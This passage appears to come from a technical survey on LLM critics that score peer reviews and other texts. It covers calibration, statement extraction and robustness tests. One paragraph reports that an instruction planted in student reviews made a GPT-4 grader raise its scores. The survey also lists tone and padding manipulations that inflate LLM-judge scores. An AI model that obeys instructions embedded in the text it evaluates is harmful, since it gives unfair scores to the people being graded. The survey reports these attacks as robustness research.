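
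### How far can stated probabilities be trusted?

A model is well calibrated if events it gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. In most calibration research, models state how sure they are of their own answers, and the results vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best model score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25 percent.

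Forecasting is harder. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market and found that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 12 to 39.5 percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a forecaster who always states the base rate. Some newer models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 percent and was right about 82 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the inputs contained no distractions.

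Being right about one's own answers is a different skill from predicting what another person will write. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, describe an item on which 60 percent of annotators choose one label and 40 percent the other. A model that is certain of the majority label counts as perfectly calibrated about the correct answer, but it misses the disagreement. A critic that states 0.98 when the true chance is 0.6 lowers its expected log score by 0.90 nats, more than four times the 0.193 nats that the two good-or-bad reviewers share.

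The prompt should ask what a randomly chosen reviewer would write, as Woodrow and Piech's prompts do for annotators, not how sure the model is that a claim is true. Ni and colleagues compared asking a model what share of annotators would pick a label with sampling the model's own answers ten times. Asking for the share came closer to the human split in 92.5 percent of comparisons. Where annotators disagreed strongly, models trained to reason on tasks with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models. Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step usually improved their estimates.

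Models also tend to avoid the middle of the scale when they state a probability. Kamath and colleagues collected 25 to 30 human ratings for each of 210 everyday inferences, such as whether traffic was worse after an accident. People often chose middling likelihoods, but the eight reasoning models rarely did. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Always Tell Me The Odds* that models also favor a few common values. They got finer estimates by training a model to spread its prediction over many small intervals and then averaging, but a designer who can only prompt a model can't do this.

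Rounding a probability distorts the score most near zero. Woodrow and Piech replace a stated zero with 0.000001, because zero has no logarithm. If a model rounds 0.004 down to zero, the score therefore falls by 8.29 nats, which is more than the PMI of "shove" and "push". The designer can forbid zero in the prompt, as Woodrow and Piech's base-rate prompt does, or set a floor higher than 0.000001 before seeing any scores.

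Another remedy is to ask the model for several estimates with weights and average them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested this with 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1-sol. Answers at the ends of the scale became less frequent in all of them, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in most configurations, the averaged probability also moved less in response to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points. This is a problem for a critic, because the first report is the new evidence it must respond to. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used problems with a known correct probability. Asking for weights along with the estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points, whereas having the model briefly work through the arithmetic almost eliminated the error.

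Token probabilities are still not the safer choice in general. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated probabilities are not, and vice versa. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model stated them.

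### Summaries of what students understand

Woodrow and Piech also tried their method on open-ended material. For each of 100 students in an online course, a teacher read four consecutive versions of the student's program and wrote a short summary of what the student understood. They tested whether a score was higher for this summary than for a generic one, which would have fit any student, when each was used as a guide to which program in a pool belonged to the student. In one version of the test, the programs came from the period that the teacher's summary covered, and in the other they came from later attempts that the teacher hadn't seen.

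| Method | Teacher's summary preferred, same period | Teacher's summary preferred, later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PromptNCE | 88.0% | 73.5% |
| Closed list | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| GEM, 8 billion parameters | 27.3% | 18.4% |

Chance is 50 percent, so the token-probability score systematically preferred the generic summary. An editor who paid reviewers by this score would have rewarded boilerplate. The model's small size may explain the result, since the 8-billion-parameter version of GEM also did much worse than the larger one on human frequencies. Woodrow and Piech report no result for the larger version here. The type of material may also matter, since a model of the same size did reasonably well when Xu and colleagues scored student reviews, where both texts were prose.

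PromptNCE's lead over the closed list fits the earlier pattern, because a student could write a practically unlimited number of programs and any list covers almost none of them. Woodrow and Piech present the study as a proof of concept. Telling a teacher's summary from one that fits any student is an easy task, yet the generic summary won about one comparison in eight for the same period and more than one in four for later attempts.

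## Should the critic compare whole texts or single statements?

To give a single yes-or-no answer or probability about two long reviews, a critic has to compare their points and decide which matches matter. If each review makes eight points, there are 64 pairs to compare. But the critic can skip most of this work by noticing that both reviews concern the same topic. A designer can instead split the peer report into single statements and ask about each one. Xu and colleagues argue that this often makes the answers more accurate, because models tend to reason more reliably about one fact than about a long passage.

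*CREDENCE (2026)*, a study of automated fact-checking, describes a checker that misjudged a compound claim. The claim was that a gene variant increases two chemical processes in neurons and causes some of the neurons to degenerate. The evidence supported both increases but contradicted the degeneration, yet the checker marked the whole claim as supported. It caught the error only when it judged the three parts separately.

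Splitting also discards information. For example, "The proof is elegant, but it covers only a trivial case" becomes one compliment and one complaint, and the list no longer shows that the complaint matters more. The gain in accuracy has to outweigh this loss. It did in the 2026 tests by Xu and colleagues, where the same model failed to penalize 3 of 37 degradations when it judged statements and 15 when it judged whole reports. Judging statements is therefore the better default for long reports, though a one-sentence answer has nothing to split.

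### Rating each of the peer's judgments

The judgment version of GPPM by Lu and colleagues was an early critic of this kind. After preprocessing, GPT-4 receives the list of judgments from the review being scored as "initial" comments and the peer's list as "additional" comments. For each additional comment, it writes a reason and then a rating.

| Rating | Relation to the scored review | Effect on the likelihood of the peer's comment |
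|---|---|---|
| −3 | Strong contradiction | Less than 1/8 |
| −2 | Moderate contradiction | About 1/4 |
| −1 | Slight contradiction | About 1/2 |
| 0 | Neutral | Unchanged |
| 1 | Slight support | About 2 times |
| 2 | Moderate support | About 4 times |
| 3 | Strong support | More than 8 times |

In one restaurant example, the first reviewer liked the crispy, saucy wings and the peer disliked the flavor of the mango habanero wings. GPT-4 rated this −1 because the first review praised the wings in general but didn't mention that flavor.

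The score is the sum of the ratings. Each step on the scale represents a doubling of the likelihood, so the sum is a rough estimate of PMI in bits. Multiplying it by 0.693 converts it to nats.

Adding the ratings is correct only if the judgments are independent, meaning that the presence of one in a review doesn't make another more or less likely. Lu and colleagues assume this, but their own example shows why it is doubtful. Four of the peer's nine comments are about plots. Three of these are rated 3, 2 and 2 because the first reviewer questioned one figure and wanted figures moved into the main paper. Together, these ratings imply that the first review made the three comments 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 times more likely. If reviewers who dislike the plots tend to make several such comments, the true factor is much smaller.

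One of those ratings also looks too high. The peer suggested line plots instead of scatter plots, which the first reviewer never discussed, yet GPT-4 gave a 2. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing the model to avoid 0 unless it can find no potential support or contradiction.

The score also leaves out every judgment that the peer could have made but didn't. A complete calculation would include the probability of each absence, but nobody can list all possible judgments about a paper. Lu and colleagues therefore omit these probabilities and acknowledge that the result is generally not an accurate estimate.

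The omission can reward guessing. Suppose one reviewer in five complains about missing baselines, and someone who hasn't read the paper includes this complaint. The model treats the complaint as based on the paper and raises the probability that the peer will complain too from 0.2 to 0.8. If the peer does, the score rises by log 4, or 1.39 nats. A complete calculation would subtract 1.39 nats if the peer doesn't, so the guess would lose 0.83 nats on average. Without that penalty, the guess gains 0.28 nats on average. A guesser still risks a negative rating if the peer praises the baselines.

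Another advantage of statements over whole reviews is that they recur. Lu and colleagues therefore tested a variant that sorts judgments into 30 clusters and counts how often each pair of reviews contains them. These counts provide the frequency table used in classical peer prediction, including the probability that a judgment is absent. The variant was less sensitive than the rating prompt on academic reviews, probably because a cluster such as "criticizes the experiments" gives little information about any particular paper.

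### Narrow questions against a trusted reference

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, also count statements, but they score students' reviews of homework against an instructor's review of the same submission. This isn't peer prediction, because the instructor's review serves as the correct answer. The method breaks the comparison into narrow tasks:

1. A model summarizes the instructor's reviews of all submissions to one assignment as a list of points, such as "the base case is correct", and groups them by topic. A follow-up prompt tells it to combine points with similar meanings.
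2. For each submission, the model records whether the instructor was positive or negative on each point. Silence counts as positive, on the assumption that the instructor would have mentioned a fault. The share of positive entries becomes the base rate.
3. The model records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's entries with the instructor's.

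The rule gives the largest reward for being right about something unusual. Suppose the instructor finds a faulty base case in one submission out of five.

| Student's review | Instructor finds a fault | Instructor finds no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a fault | 1 | 0.375 |
| Calls the base case correct | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who always reports a fault without checking scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 on average. Always calling the base case correct scores 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as saying nothing. A student who checks and answers correctly scores 0.7. Guessing therefore has no advantage over saying nothing, unlike in the judgment version of GPPM.

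These numbers use the rule as printed in a follow-up study, *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). One definition in the original paper swaps the scores for the two kinds of mistake, which would let a student earn 0.575 by always calling the base case correct.

Wu and Hartline assume that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing about it. If the model also reads every text correctly, honest reporting is the best strategy. A second theorem, which allows for a model that makes mistakes, shows that students who haven't looked at the submission can't expect to beat the score for "I don't know", whatever they write. The model may misread their reviews, but the resulting entries are still guesses about a randomly drawn submission, and the scoring rule doesn't reward guesses. The theorem doesn't cover students who have read the submission and then try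 to exploit the model's mistakes.

The printed prompts depart from this design by giving the model the instructor's review of the same submission before step 3. In that step, the model answers yes if the student gives the same reason as the instructor or if neither mentions that reason. This answer doesn't distinguish a student who disagrees from one who is silent. The second theorem also no longer applies directly, because its proof requires the student's entries to be independent of what the instructor wrote about that submission. A designer who wants the guarantee should have the model read the student's review separately.

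Wu and Hartline tested the method with GPT-4 on data from three university courses, two on algorithms and one on mechanism design. They ranked the students in each course by average score and compared this ranking with two others, based on the instructor's scores for the written reviews and on overall course grades. "Direct" in the table means that GPT-4 received the instructor's scoring scale and both reviews, and gave a score from 0 to 10.

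| | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 24 | 12 |
| Reviews | 276 | 240 | 112 |
| Elicitation GPT and instructor's scores | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Direct GPT-4 and instructor's scores | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Elicitation GPT and course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Direct GPT-4 and course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's scores and course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

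Scores from the direct question agreed better with the instructor's in the two larger courses, while Elicitation GPT was more consistent and tracked course grades better than the instructor's scores did. Each ranking covered only 12 to 24 students, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The figures come from the most consistent of four scoring variants, which counts only the two topics with the most points. In the second algorithms course, the other three variants had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.42 with the instructor's scores.

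The scores from the direct question were easy to manipulate. Wu and Hartline added an instruction to each student's review that told the model to score a little higher, and the average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report no such test for Elicitation GPT and rely on the theorems instead.

To use this method in peer prediction, a designer would need many items that could have the same faults. Submissions to one homework assignment meet this condition, but the faults that conference papers on different subjects could share are mostly general ones, such as unclear writing.

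### Subtracting the support for unrelated statements

The statement-level score by Xu and colleagues needs neither a trusted reference nor a table of frequencies. It keeps the scored report x whole and splits the peer report y into K statements. For each statement, the model answers whether x supports or agrees with it. A yes counts as +½ and a no as −½, and the critic's value for the pair is the average:

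T(x, y) = (1/K) Σ t(x, statement k of y)

The designer then repeats this with a report on a different item and subtracts:

score = T(x, matched report) − T(x, mismatched report)

If there are several matched or mismatched reports, the designer averages T over each group before subtracting. The halves cancel, so the score is the share of matched statements that x supports minus the share of mismatched statements that x supports.

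Here is an example with one specific and one generic review of the paper on symmetric functions. The mismatched statements come from a review of a paper on speech recognition.

| Peer's statement | Specific review supports it | Generic review supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: the problem is already well understood | Yes | No |
| Matched: a step in the proof is unclear | Yes | No |
| Matched: the paper needs more experiments | Yes | Yes |
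| Matched: the plots are hard to read | No | No |
| Mismatched: the recordings are too noisy | No | No |
| Mismatched: the paper needs more experiments | Yes | Yes |
| Mismatched: the system is too slow | No | No |
| Mismatched: the test omits regional accents | No | No |

The specific review supports 3 of 4 matched statements and 1 of 4 mismatched ones, so it scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The generic review supports 1 of 4 in each group and scores 0. Its request for more experiments adds nothing to its score in this example because it fits both papers equally well. Subtracting the mismatched share removes the reward for guessing common complaints, as the base rates do in Elicitation GPT.

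The expected score can't exceed the TVD-MI between the scored report and the list of statements, because T always lies between −½ and ½. By the data processing inequality, that TVD-MI can't exceed the TVD-MI between the two full reports. So extraction errors can make the expected score too low, but they can't raise it above the true shared information.

Averaging usually keeps the score well below this limit. Suppose every honest review supports three of four matched statements and one of four mismatched ones, for an averaged score of 0.5. A critic that answered yes whenever a review supported at least half of the statements would separate the pairs perfectly and score 1. But it would still give full marks to a review that dropped one of its three supported points. The averaged score would fall to 0.25, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep the third point.

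The critic scores both contradiction and silence as −½. A reviewer who calls the proof flawless therefore gets the same score on the statement about the unclear step as one who never mentions the proof. GPPM's seven-point scale distinguishes the two, but it requires the model to judge how strong the contradiction is.

Xu and colleagues normally used one matched report and four mismatched ones from similar items, with Claude Haiku 4.5 extracting and judging the statements. If each report contains eight statements, this takes 40 questions plus the extraction calls, compared with 5 questions for whole reports. With four statements per report, one wrong answer about a matched statement changes the score by 0.25, while one about a mismatched statement changes it by only 0.06. An editor who can run more questions would therefore do better to add matched peer reports first, where they exist.

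### Errors in extracting the statements

All three designs depend on a model that turns prose into a list of claims, and its mistakes affect every later answer. *VetScore (2026)*, a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, gives a rough idea of how common these mistakes are. A manual check found problems in 11 of 120 passages: the extraction slightly changed the meaning of five, split three incompletely, left unclear what a word such as "it" referred to in two, and produced an uninformative claim in one. Correcting the lists changed the scores of the affected passages by only 0.07 on average. Reviews may be harder to split than factual answers because they contain more opinions and qualifications.

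**Merged claims.** Lu and colleagues' prompt for restaurant reviews forbids combining two evaluations in one line, but the model still returned "immediate seating and great service" as one judgment. In the academic example, one of the peer's lines asks for important plots in the main paper and also questions whether the experiments were repeated. The first review supports only the request about plots. GPT-4 noted this in its reason but still gave the line a 2. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification (2026)* reports the same recurring error in fact-checking, where models accepted unsplit claims on partial evidence. In peer prediction, this error favors generic reviews, which can get credit for a specific criticism by matching the general remark attached to it.

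Extracting single statements from a review can drop its caveats. In Wu and Hartline's sample output, one instructor calls the answers correct and clear "though there is a typo in part 1". The model groups this comment under the positive point "Correct and Clear Presentation of Answers", along with a review that says only that part A is correct. A student who noticed the typo might then appear to disagree with the instructor. An extraction prompt should therefore require each statement to keep its caveats, even if this makes the statement longer.

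Statements can also lose the context that gives them meaning. "This assumption is unrealistic" is useless on a list unless the reader knows which assumption it refers to. Claimify, the extraction method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims (2025)*, adds such context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark what the model inferred, which is less reliable than what the author wrote. Context added for a critic should be as narrow as possible, because a review that merely mentions the paper's topic may seem to support every statement that names it.

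Models can split the same criticism into different numbers of statements. One might extract "the experiments are weak" where another lists three weaknesses. GPPM adds up its ratings, so the longer list can triple the criticism's effect, and scores vary more for reviewers whose peers make more statements. The average used by Xu and colleagues keeps the score within fixed limits, but a criticism split into three still counts three times as much as one left whole. Reviewers can't exploit this directly, because the statements come from someone else's report.

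Counting statements also does little to measure their importance, so a misplaced figure can weigh as much as a false theorem. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* uses scores from instructors or an LLM judge to learn how much weight to give each point, while keeping the rule proper. Its scores were closer to the instructors' than the earlier method's were, but it requires scored examples, which an editor may not have.

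With a weak model, extraction can be the main source of error. When Wu and Hartline replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the correlation with the instructor's scores fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one algorithms course and to 0.11 in the other. They traced the problem to GPT-3.5's summaries, which tended to scatter related points across different topics. Xu and colleagues suggest extracting the statements several times independently to reduce noise, but this can't restore a caveat that the model drops every time.

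## How can critic prompts be tested and chosen when there is no correct answer?

Without correct answers, a designer can't measure a critic's accuracy but can alter reports in known ways and check whether their scores move in the right direction. In 2026, Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a common set of tests and used it to compare critics with LLM judges.

### Three tests

The correlation test compares scores on unaltered reports with human ratings. It shows whether a score tracks quality in ordinary use, but not what happens once people try to raise their scores.

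The degradation test removes information from each report and checks whether the average score falls. The manipulation test changes each report without adding information and checks that the average score doesn't rise. Each test uses six alterations.

| Degradation | What happens to the report |
|---|---|
| Random replacement | A report on another item takes its place |
| Sentence deletion | Every other sentence disappears |
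| Deletion and completion | Every other sentence disappears, and a model fills the gaps using only the rest |
| Surface report | A model writes a new report from weak context, such as an abstract |
| Extreme compression | A model shortens the report to, for example, a tenth of its length |
| Opinion flip | The verdict changes to its opposite, while structure and vocabulary stay the same |

| Manipulation | What happens to the report |
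|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A model rewrites it with the same meaning |
| Padding | The same empty sentences follow every report |
| Positive shift | The tone becomes more favorable |
| Negative shift | The tone becomes less favorable |
| Hedging | Firm claims become noncommittal |
| Exaggeration | Every claim takes its strongest form |

The reports come from seven datasets. One contains the homework reviews from Wu and Hartline's *ElicitationGPT*.

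| Dataset | Reports | Number | Compared with | Human ratings in the correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews of papers | 300 | Peer review | No |
| Peer grading, homework | Student reviews | 534 | Instructor's review | Yes |
| Peer grading, project proposals | Student reviews | 165 | Peer review | Yes |
| SummEval | Summaries | 800 | Reference summary | Yes |
| SPACE | Summaries of opinions | 50 | Reference summary | No |
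| LFQA-E | Long answers | 320 | Reference answer | No |
| MedAESQA | Medical answers | 400 | Reference answer | Yes |

Only the ICLR reviews and the reviews of project proposals match the peer prediction setting. In the other five datasets, the comparison text is a trusted reference. Some alterations don't make sense for some texts, such as flipping the opinion of a medical answer. This leaves 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests, with about 200 reports each for the larger datasets.

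### Four design choices

Xu and colleagues classify scores by four choices: which kind of mutual information to estimate; which formula to use; whether to work with tokens, statements or whole reports; and whether to read token probabilities or ask the model a question.

The formulas use the ratio r(x, y) = P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)), whose logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). A "direct" formula substitutes the model's estimate of r into the definition of mutual information. A "variational" formula compares the matched report y with a mismatched report y′.

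| Measure | Direct | Variational |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon mutual information | log r(x, y) | 1 + log r(x, y) − r(x, y′) |
| TVD-MI | ½ \|1 − 1/r(x, y)\| | t(x, y) − t(x, y′), where t is ½ if r is above 1 and −½ if it is below |

With a perfect model, all four formulas have the right average, but errors affect them differently. Only the variational formula for TVD-MI works with a yes-or-no answer, because the other three need the size of r.

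Token probabilities apply to tokens, while questions can be about statements or whole reports. Combining these three options with the four formulas gives twelve possible scores. Three of them existed before: the judgment version of GPPM, the whole-text critic of Robertson and Koyejo, and GEM, which estimates PMI from token probabilities.

The choice of formula can determine whether scores correlate positively or negatively with human ratings. With token probabilities, scores from the direct Shannon formula had correlations of 0.460 for the homework reviews and 0.475 for the proposal reviews. Scores from the variational Shannon formula had correlations of −0.218 and −0.355, probably because that formula subtracts r instead of log r. If the model overestimates log r for a mismatched pair by 5 nats, the penalty becomes about 148 times too large.

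The direct TVD-MI formula also had negative correlations on both datasets when a model rated whole reports. The ratings represent values of r from 1/8 (strong contradiction) to 8 (strong support). The formula above gives a score of 3.5 to a review that strongly contradicts its peer, but only 0.44 to one that strongly agrees. It measures how far a pair of reviews is from independence, so it is unsuitable for paying individual reviewers.

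### Results

Testing all twelve scores in full would have cost too much, so Xu and colleagues kept the formula with the best correlations for each kind of input: GEM for tokens, and the variational TVD-MI formula for whole reports and for statements. The table gives the range of correlations over the four rated datasets and the number of failed tests.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed, of 37 | Manipulations rewarded, of 30 |
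|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Whole-text critic | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement critic | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge, GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |

A judge had the highest correlation on each rated dataset. A designer who chose by correlation alone would pick GPT-5-mini and reward 19 of the 30 manipulations. The gains from manipulation can be large. For example, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose by 1.23 standard deviations when a model made ICLR reviews more positive.

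Judges also scored some degraded reports higher than the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored medical answers written from the question alone 1.18 standard deviations higher, while the whole-text critic's scores hardly changed. It is unclear which scores were right, because a model can answer many medical questions well without further context. Xu and colleagues assume that a surface report is less informative than the original, and this assumption is safer for a review written from an abstract.

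### Reading the tests together

A critic that gave every report the same score would pass all 30 manipulation tests and miss all 37 degradations. The whole-text critic passed every manipulation test, but that result means little unless it is read alongside the 15 degradations the critic missed.

This critic does respond to content, since its scores for ICLR reviews fell by 8.98 standard deviations when a review of another paper replaced the original. But the scores barely changed when the review was extremely compressed (+0.01), replaced with one a model wrote from the abstract (−0.12), or given the opposite verdict (−0.05). Even a very short review can show which paper it is about, which is enough for a critic asked whether two reviews describe the same item.

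Extreme compression raised this critic's scores by 0.34 standard deviations on medical answers and 0.19 on SummEval. These gains don't count among the 30 manipulation tests because Xu and colleagues classify compression as a degradation, but an author paid according to the critic's scores could still earn more by compressing a text. By the data processing inequality, the compressed texts can't share more information with the reference than the originals do, so the critic must have scored the originals too low.

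The statement critic missed only the surface reports on SummEval and the two question-answering datasets. It also penalized flipped opinions more heavily, with scores on the homework reviews falling by 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the whole-text critic. The prompt's wording explains this well, because a flipped review still describes the same item but no longer supports the same statements. Mutual information alone doesn't require this penalty, so a designer who wants to penalize false verdicts has to write the critic's question to test for agreement.

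Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but not as a critic. Hedging the claims in ICLR reviews raised the scores it gave as a judge by 0.59 standard deviations and lowered the scores it gave as a statement critic by 0.19. Xu and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the design rather than the model. The statement critic is better evidence for this than the whole-text critic, because it also notices most degradations. The comparison doesn't show which part of the design helps, since the judge and the critic differ in their question, their answer scale and their use of mismatched reports.

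### How much a pass proves

A score passes a manipulation test if the manipulation doesn't raise its average significantly, so a noisy score passes more easily. GEM failed on the homework reviews, where padding raised its scores by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.05. The whole-text critic passed on SummEval, even though the estimated rise was twice as large, because the interval was wider (0.12 ± 0.13).

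A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below a limit fixed in advance, such as 0.1 standard deviations, so that a critic could not pass just by being noisy. But narrowing an interval from ±0.13 to ±0.05 takes about 1,350 reports, nearly seven times the 200 the study used.

Technical failures may also have helped scores pass. When the model that altered the reports returned an error, the software could leave the text unchanged, making a manipulation look harmless or a degradation look undetected. Xu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

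Some of the noise comes from the critics, which answered each question only once. Xu and colleagues suggest asking each question repeatedly and using more mismatched reports.

Their manipulations were also fixed in advance, whereas an author who can submit many versions would keep the one that scores best. Xu and colleagues recommend adding a test in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score. Without that test, a critic with zero failures has only been shown to resist six known manipulations.

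### Choosing the prompt with the highest score

These tests can reject a bad prompt, but several prompts may pass. For yes-or-no critics, the designer can then score each remaining prompt on a sample of matched and mismatched pairs and choose the one with the highest score. No prompt's expected score exceeds the true TVD-MI, so the prompt with the highest expected score comes closest to it. This method follows from that bound, but none of the studies described here has tested it on critic prompts.

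It needs no human ratings, because the designer already knows which reports belong to the same item. This is an advantage over earlier ways of choosing prompts without labels. Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, chose prompts for ordinary tasks by the mutual information between the input X and the model's answer Y:

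I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) explains that the formula gives higher scores to prompts whose answers vary across inputs but have low uncertainty for each one. With GPT-3, prompts chosen this way performed nearly as well as the best available prompt, although Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy.

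The warning is important for critics. Suppose a prompt asks whether the first report is longer than the second. The model can answer confidently, and the answer is yes for about half of all pairs, so the prompt reaches the maximum of log 2, or 0.693 nats. But the answer is yes equally often for matched and mismatched pairs, so the critic's score is zero.

Another option is to have a judge compare the outputs of two prompts, as *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) did for ordinary tasks. Its method beat other label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a geometry task, the judge was barely better than chance at recognizing the correct answer, and the chosen prompt was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one chosen with labels. Choosing a critic prompt this way would bring back the judge's weaknesses for no benefit, because the matched and mismatched pairs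 already serve as labels.

### How many pairs does the choice need?

The critic that compares verdicts, with yes rates of 0.8 and 0.5, scores 0.3. With 200 pairs of each kind, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.045

This is enough to tell a useful prompt from a useless one, but not to tell two good prompts apart. If another prompt's true score is 0.05 higher and the designer tests the two prompts on separate samples, each sample needs about 2,600 pairs of each kind to give an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference at the 5 percent level.

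Testing both prompts on the same pairs takes far fewer pairs, because only those on which the prompts disagree matter. If they disagree on 10 percent of pairs, about 620 pairs of each kind are enough. The pairs should come from different items, since three reviews of one paper form three pairs that share reviewers. An editor with 300 papers therefore has 300 independent matched pairs and, at the same rate of disagreement, could reliably detect a difference of about 0.07.

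When a designer tries many prompts and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the prompt's true score, because the prompt won partly by luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true score of 0.3, and the designer tests each on a separate set of 200 pairs of each kind. The highest measured score will be about 0.37. Using the same pairs for all ten prompts reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

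The designer should therefore choose the prompt on one set of items and measure its score on another. If the chosen prompt scores 0.3 on 200 new pairs of each kind, the designer can be about 95 percent confident that the true TVD-MI is at least 0.3 − 1.645 × 0.045, or about 0.23. The designer can't draw the same conclusion from the score used to select the prompt.

### Which mismatched pairs?

The choice of mismatched pairs determines what a high score means. For example, an editor comparing a prompt about topics with a prompt about criticisms can use a mismatched review of a random paper or of another paper on the same topic.

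| | Prompt about topics | Prompt about criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on matched pairs | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Yes on mismatched pairs, random paper | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Yes on mismatched pairs, same topic | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Score with random papers | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Score with papers on the same topic | 0.08 | 0.40 |

If the pairs came from random papers, the editor would choose the prompt about topics and pay reviewers for naming the subject. Pairs from papers on the same topic would lead the editor to choose the prompt about criticisms instead. Both results are valid because the two sets of pairs measure different things. Using papers on the same topic leaves only the information that reviews share beyond that topic, much as including an abstract in the prompt does for GSPPM.

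Xu and colleagues drew mismatched homework reviews from the same class and mismatched LFQA-E answers from the same topic category, but a mismatched ICLR 2026 review could come from any other paper. This looser matching probably contributed to the whole-text critic responding very strongly to random replacement but not to subtler damage.

Mismatched items can also be too similar. If two papers use the same flawed method, a reviewer who points out the flaw will appear to agree with reviews of both papers and lose credit for a valid criticism. The editor has to decide which information should earn a reviewer no credit, then choose mismatched items that have that information in common. The editor has to do this before comparing prompts, because scores based on different mismatched pairs aren't comparable.

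Even with suitable pairs, the prompt with the highest score may not create the best incentives. A critic that only has to recognize the right paper can score near 1 while ignoring half of a review. The designer should therefore choose among prompts that have passed the degradation tests.

### Automatic search

Researchers have automated the search for better evaluator prompts, mostly to make judges' ratings match human ones. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) searches 12,960 combinations of eight features of a judge's prompt, including the answer scale, the number of examples, the source of the criteria and the order of the parts.

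The search starts from a standard prompt and changes one feature at a time to estimate how much each setting helps. It then repeatedly modifies the best prompts, favoring the most promising settings. Wen and colleagues allowed 71 trials per criterion, used half of each dataset for the search and tested the best prompt on the other half. On average, correlation with human ratings was 29.4 percent higher than with the standard prompt. For GPT-4o-mini on SummEval, it rose from 0.432 to 0.564. The method also beat hand-written prompts when the search had only about 100 rated examples per dataset.

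The best settings varied by task and model, so a designer can't rely on one fixed set. Ten examples in the prompt tended to help GPT-4o-mini and hurt Qwen2.5-14B. The exception was having the judge write its own reference answer along with the rating, which was the most harmful setting for both models.

A similar search could maximize a critic's score on matched and mismatched pairs, with no human ratings. But chance would inflate the winning prompt's score more in such a search. If 71 equally good prompts each had an independent standard error of 0.045, the highest score would be about 0.11 too high on average.

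An improvement after optimization doesn't prove that the optimizer learned the intended distinction. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which a model reads its mistakes, writes feedback and revises the prompt. They deliberately gave the optimizer wrong answers to science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems, and found no significant loss of accuracy on new problems. The result was the same when a second model wrote the feedback and its own prompt was also optimized.

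Melcer and colleagues think the gains come mostly from general instructions, such as reasoning step by step or answering in the right format. Checking candidates on a separate validation set helped inconsistently, though five runs per setup were too few to detect a moderate benefit. Their experiment suggests a control for critic prompts, in which the labels that mark pairs as matched or mismatched are scrambled, the prompt is optimized again, and both prompts are compared on correctly labeled new pairs. If both improve equally, the optimizer has learned nothing specific about shared information.

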